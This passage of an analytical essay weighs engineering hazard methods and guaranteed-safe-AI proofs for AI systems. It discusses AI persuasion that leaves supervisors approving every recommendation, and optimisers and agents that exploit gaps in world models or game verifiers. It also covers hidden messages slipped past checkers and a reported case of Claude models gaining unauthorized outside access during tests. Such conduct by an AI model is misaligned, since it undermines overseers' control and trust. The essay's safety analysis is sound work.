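Engineers developed their boundary rules for products such as brakes and reactors, whose purpose they know before they start. People may put a capable AI system to thousands of uses, and much of its effect on the world comes from what they do with its answers. It may also search far more options than its designers considered. These differences weaken several of the rules, although engineers can partly correct for this.

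### Influence beyond the designers' control

In STPA, the system boundary encloses whatever the designers have some control over. For an AI assistant, that includes the model's training, the filters on its output and the tools it can use, but not the programmer who copies code the assistant wrote into a hospital's booking system, or the voter who changes sides after a long conversation with it. Yet much of the harm an assistant could do would come through the actions of people like these. An analyst who followed the rule would draw no arrow from the assistant's answer to the hospital's patients, and might never ask how a bad answer could reach them.

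Persuasion can also make the control structure diagram inaccurate. The diagram places a human supervisor above the AI system and treats the system's reports as feedback. If the reports are so convincing that the supervisor approves every recommendation, the AI system in effect makes the decisions, though the diagram still shows the supervisor in charge. An analyst could find this problem in STPA's fourth step, which covers misleading feedback, but would have to consider feedback that misleads by being persuasive, as well as feedback that is late or missing.

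The best reply is to state the hazard at the system boundary, as Leveson and Thomas do for the nuclear plant. For a coding assistant, the hazard could be "the assistant delivers code with an exploitable flaw". Its developers can then test for flaws without modelling the hospital that uses the code, because patients can be harmed by such a flaw only if the code contains one. For a medical assistant, the hazard could be recommending a dose above the safe maximum.

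Drawing the boundary at the system's output works when someone can recognise the hazard in the output itself, but less well when the same output is harmless to one person and harmful to another. A true statement about a vaccine's side effects may help a doctor but, out of context, frighten a parent into refusing the vaccine. To decide whether the statement is hazardous, the analyst needs to know who will read it, but the boundary was supposed to leave the reader out. The analyst could assume the worst possible reader, but then almost any statement would count as a hazard.

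The reply also works only if someone has already thought of the hazard. An analyst who assumes the worst wind will account for every town near a plant, but that kind of assumption won't help them identify persuasion as a hazard.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Ammann's defence of the approach, accepts part of this objection. Ammann considers the approach less suited to problems that depend on what individual people do, unless their actions average out. For example, a city's electricity demand is fairly predictable even though a single household's is not. Ammann also doubts that the approach could produce safe chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety formally.

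The same post says that guaranteed safe AI is meant for systems that may be able to exploit human psychology. A commenter asked how anyone would build a sound over-approximation of human psychology, meaning a model that allows for everything people might do. Ammann's design partly avoids the need for such a model by putting a checker between the AI system and the world. If the checker lets through only a list of generator settings, the system has little opportunity to persuade anyone, but the commenter's question still applies if the checker lets through a written report.

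### A system with no fixed function

An ISO 26262 team starts from a vehicle function, but a general-purpose model has no single function to start from. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) argues that this makes the model's risks impossible to assess as a whole. Khlaaf observes that most audits of algorithms test a system's general properties without defining the conditions in which it will operate. Without those conditions, a general model has too many possible applications, and therefore too many risks, for anyone to work through.

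Khlaaf proposes borrowing the operational design domain from automated driving. Once developers have defined one for an AI system, analysts can look for hazards within it and for ways the system could end up outside it.

Risk ratings need a defined domain, because nobody can say how often a language model in general is in a dangerous situation. But a hospital that uses one to summarise discharge letters can count how many letters mention a drug allergy, and can test how often a nurse notices when the summary leaves the allergy out. These figures play much the same role as exposure and controllability do for a car.

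Khlaaf also warns developers not to treat a system as safe just because it does what they intended, since the intended behaviour may cause harm. The anti-theft device on the Washington ferry is a simple example. Aligning an AI system with its designers' goals therefore doesn't replace a hazard analysis.

Khlaaf also argues that FMEA and fault trees are unsuitable for AI, because engineers developed them for hardware that fails at random and at measurable rates. Software failures are systematic: the same flaw causes a failure whenever the same conditions recur, until someone changes the design. Unlike a second pump, which may keep working when the first wears out, a second copy of a model will tend to make the same mistake as the first. This is a good reason not to multiply failure rates for AI components, but a weaker reason to abandon FMEA altogether, because a team can list functions and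 interfaces, as Campean and Henshall do for the fuel pump, without giving them failure rates.

Proponents of safety proofs can reply that developers should restrict what they deploy. Ammann thinks the approach fits well-understood domains where chaotic dynamics do not dominate, such as electricity grids, supply chains and some research and development processes. Each application would be narrow, but developers could use the same procedure to produce many of them.

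One drawback of restricting AI is that developers give up some uses, including open-ended conversation. The commenter who asked about human psychology also asked for an estimate of how much economically valuable work AI could still do if developers limited it to tasks they could formally verify. Without that estimate, it is hard to say whether the restriction would be a minor inconvenience or would remove most of the reason for using AI.

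Software outside the model has to enforce the domain restriction, because the model behind the hospital's summary tool can still write code or give legal advice if a user finds a way to ask for it. Each new use needs its own analysis, even if the model has not changed.

Competitors may not accept the same limits. In the 2024 talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds supported using AI to write verified software but called it "uncompetitive" as a substitute for generally capable AI. Later events at ARIA partly support this. Its Safeguarded AI programme originally set out to build consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only through verifiable gatekeepers. In May 2026, Ammann wrote that timely international agreement on this had become less likely. The programme had also assumed that high-risk AI with both civilian and harmful uses might not become openly available,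 but it now regards this assumption as false. An analyst can still make one hospital's tool manageable by narrowing its domain, but the analysis does not cover the same model offered elsewhere without the restriction.

### Gaps that an optimiser finds

Nuclear analysts may leave out a sufficiently rare event, such as a meteorite striking a reactor, partly because nothing is trying to cause it. An AI system that compares many options and picks the one with the best score can end up favoring options that lead to omitted events, because an option may score well when the system's world model leaves out the harm it would do.

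In an invented example, an AI system draws up a power grid's maintenance plan once a year. Its world model omits a fault that causes a blackout if crews work on two particular lines in the same week. In ordinary planning, one plan in 10,000 schedules both jobs in the same week, so the team gives the omitted pathway a probability of 10⁻⁴.

The AI system's reward depends on how cheap its plan is. The two lines are close to each other, and doing both jobs in one week saves so much that any plan with this feature is cheaper than any plan without it. The system drafts 100 plans and submits the cheapest. If each draft independently has the ordinary one-in-10,000 chance of combining the jobs, the probability that the submitted plan combines them is:

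1 − (1 − 10⁻⁴)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁻²

The probability rises further as the system compares more drafts:

| Drafts compared | Probability that the chosen plan uses the omitted pathway |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |

With 100 drafts, a team that assigned this omission a probability of only 10⁻⁴ would underestimate it about a hundredfold, even though the proof contained no mistake. This can happen without the system knowing about the fault or intending any harm.

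The effect occurs only if the omission makes some plans look better than they are. If combining the jobs made a plan more expensive, choosing the cheapest draft would push the probability far below 10⁻⁴. Teams can therefore keep using frequency rules for events that the AI system's choices cannot affect, such as a meteorite strike. For other events, a frequency measured while people ran the grid may not hold once an optimiser runs it.

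Researchers have described the same mechanism in other settings. Wang and colleagues warn that a system planning with a learned world model can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), which discusses AI agents that write software, defines reward hacking as exploiting an omission in the requirements or in the model of the environment. An agent can do this without deception or any intent to evade evaluation. The paper notes that such omissions existed long before AI agents, but that agents try solutions orders of magnitude faster than people do. If the same tests are used to guide the search and evaluate the result, the search favours programs that fit the tests over programs that do what people wanted.

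Experiments in 2026 found systems doing this:

- **Hidden safety scores:** *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) revisits the AI Safety Gridworlds, small simulated worlds where researchers measure safety separately from the reward the agent receives. Training agents directly on the reward reliably raised it, but did not improve their hidden safety performance and sometimes made it worse.
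- **Rules and lists:** *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) studies models trained with rewards from an automatic checker, on tasks where they should find a general rule that explains some examples. The models exploited assumptions in the checker and gave answers that passed without doing the intended reasoning. Asked for a rule that identifies even numbers, for instance, a model could simply list the even numbers in the examples.

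*AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides such cases into two overlapping groups. In the first, the scoring rule is wrong, and designers have to change what they reward. In the second, the scoring rule may be reasonable, but the simulated environment has a bug or a missing constraint, and designers have to repair it. For a safety proof, the first group corresponds roughly to a gap in the specification and the second to a gap in the world model.

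The experiments show that an analyst can't assume a gap in a safety proof will stay unused merely because people rarely came across it. The tasks were artificial, so the experiments don't show how often an AI system would find a gap in a real proof.

Dalrymple argues in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that a proof checker is much harder to exploit than tests, because the AI system must establish correctness for all cases instead of a sample. A proof would therefore close the gap between the tests and the specification in these experiments. But it would cover only the cases in the world model, so the maintenance planner's proof would still be valid for the plan that causes the blackout.

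Engineers usually respond by assuming the worst instead of relying on frequencies. In STPA-Sec, a version of STPA for security, analysts ask which system states they must prevent, without first estimating how likely an attack is. For the grid, the team would assume that the AI system will schedule the two jobs together if the rules permit it. The team would then either forbid that combination or add the fault to the model, but both remedies require someone to know about the fault.

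For gaps nobody knows about, the team can limit the search. It could let the system compare fewer drafts, or accept only plans that closely resemble ones operators have used safely before. This gives up some of the savings, which is easier to justify for a grid than for a delivery schedule.

Ammann proposes another kind of limit, intended for an AI system that hides harmful information in its answers. The verifier would have to prove both that a solution is correct and that no other solution is. The system could then communicate at most one bit, by either giving the answer or declining. This is a strong defence against hidden messages, but it would not help with the maintenance plan. If the specification requires the cheapest safe plan, the only correct answer is the plan that is cheapest in the model, and that plan combines the two jobs.

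### Interfaces assumed to be closed

Engineers usually list what crosses a boundary, so they may leave out a connection that everyone believes is closed. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test environments connected to the internet.

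An isolation assumption therefore needs checking while the system operates. The US Department of Energy's FMEA guide has analysts assume that the inputs a system needs are always present. Assuming isolation means assuming instead that an unwanted connection is always absent, and this assumption can fail just as easily.

This problem can be fixed within the existing guidance. A team can give each closed interface its own row in the table of assumptions, with a way to check it. For the AI system that sets a power grid's generators, the row might read "no connection to the public internet". The check could be a regular attempt to reach an outside address from inside the system, and an alarm for any outgoing traffic. The alarm should not depend on the settings meant to block that traffic, because one mistake could then open the connection and disable the alarm.

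The team can check only the connections it has thought of. A network test would not reveal that a technician carries files in and out on a laptop, so someone has to look at how people use the equipment. Nuclear analysts do this when they walk around a site to confirm their assumptions.

### Can anyone model the surroundings well enough?

The repairs so far assume that a team can write a useful model once it knows what to include. In 2024 Andrew Dickson argued that this is unrealistic for the AI threats that matter most. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes his main points. Dickson expected any guarantee to cover only "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world, probably for short periods. A proof about the physical world would also need detailed data on starting conditions, and that data is often unavailable.

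Dickson gave the example of the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers formally verified that the program's design was free of internal errors, but they did not prove that the rover would land or that a short circuit would not stop the computer.

Ammann answered that a sound over-approximation allows for a range of starting conditions, so it doesn't need precise data on them. Dickson had also described the approach as promising a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe objected that a safety specification can include probabilities, so the result may be an upper limit on the chance of harm.

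These replies answer the claim that a model has to be perfect, but they don't show that a team can find a range wide enough to be true and narrow enough to be useful. Ammann mentions a table tennis robot from Google DeepMind that learned entirely in simulation. The soft rubber of the bat was the hardest thing to model, and the robot's designers represented it with three extra springs. The robot could then beat most human players. But as Ammann acknowledges, nobody has certified how far the springs can differ from real rubber. So although the example is good evidence that a simple model can support skilled behaviour, it is weak evidence that such a model can support a proof.

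Ammann's answer on short periods is more convincing. If an advanced controller runs a system and a simpler backup can take over, the verifier has to prove only that the system will stay, over the next couple of steps, in a state from which the backup can recover. It doesn't have to prove that the advanced controller will be safe for months. This suits a grid or a car, where trouble appears quickly and a safe state exists. It suits advice or published code much less, because the harm may appear months later and no backup can retract what has been released.

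The two sides disagree most sharply about biology. Dickson doubted that anyone could build a provably safe DNA synthesis machine, since predicting whether a virus is dangerous would mean simulating a whole human body. Ammann proposes a much smaller boundary, a patch of cell membrane with a radius of 100 nanometres. To show that a virus cannot infect people, researchers would check every pairing of a viral protein with a protein on the surface of human cells to see whether any could let the virus in. This test would also rule out some useful gene therapies, which have to enter cells too.

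Ammann admits that this is beyond current capabilities. In the 2024 talk, Hatfield-Dodds called such modelling "wildly past the state of the art" and pointed out that biologists do not know what much of human RNA does. The proposal also has a boundary problem that better computing would not solve. A test for entry into human cells would miss a DNA sequence that encodes a toxin, or a virus that destroys crops, unless the team had listed those losses separately.

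Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the 2024 paper with Dalrymple, proposes a way to avoid the biology in a comment on Ammann's post. A biosafety board would approve a list of permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that nobody, including an AI system, could make the machine produce anything else. This is the most practical of the proposals because it turns a question about the human body into one about a machine. The biological judgement moves outside the system boundary and becomes an assumption that the board's list is safe. Researchers would also have to wait for approval before making anything new.

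Replying to Ammann, Hatfield-Dodds complained that when advocates are asked whether the approach is feasible, they describe it as suited to closed, well-understood domains, but when asked why it matters, they describe it as necessary for current or near-future AI. That criticism is fair, since success with a power grid would not make a general chatbot safe. Hatfield-Dodds also argued that monitoring a system during operation would be pointless if its designers really had a guarantee. This is less fair, because a guarantee depends on its premises, and monitoring checks whether they hold.

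Results since then have favoured the proponents on software. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, reported that the success rate of automatic program verification had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. When AI systems had to write both a program and its proof, they succeeded in 82% of cases in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. Ammann also cites older evidence from HACMS, a US defence research programme in which verified components withstood sustained attempts to break into real systems, including a crewed helicopter.

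These results concern finding proofs about code, which is already written in a formal language. They weaken the objection that proofs take too much labour, but leave Dickson's doubts about the physical and social world largely untested. For fields where causes are uncertain, such as epidemiology and macroeconomics, Ammann's 2026 plan suggests that verifiers may have to check whether a model is consistent instead of whether it is correct. A consistent model of an epidemic could still leave out one of the ways the disease spreads.
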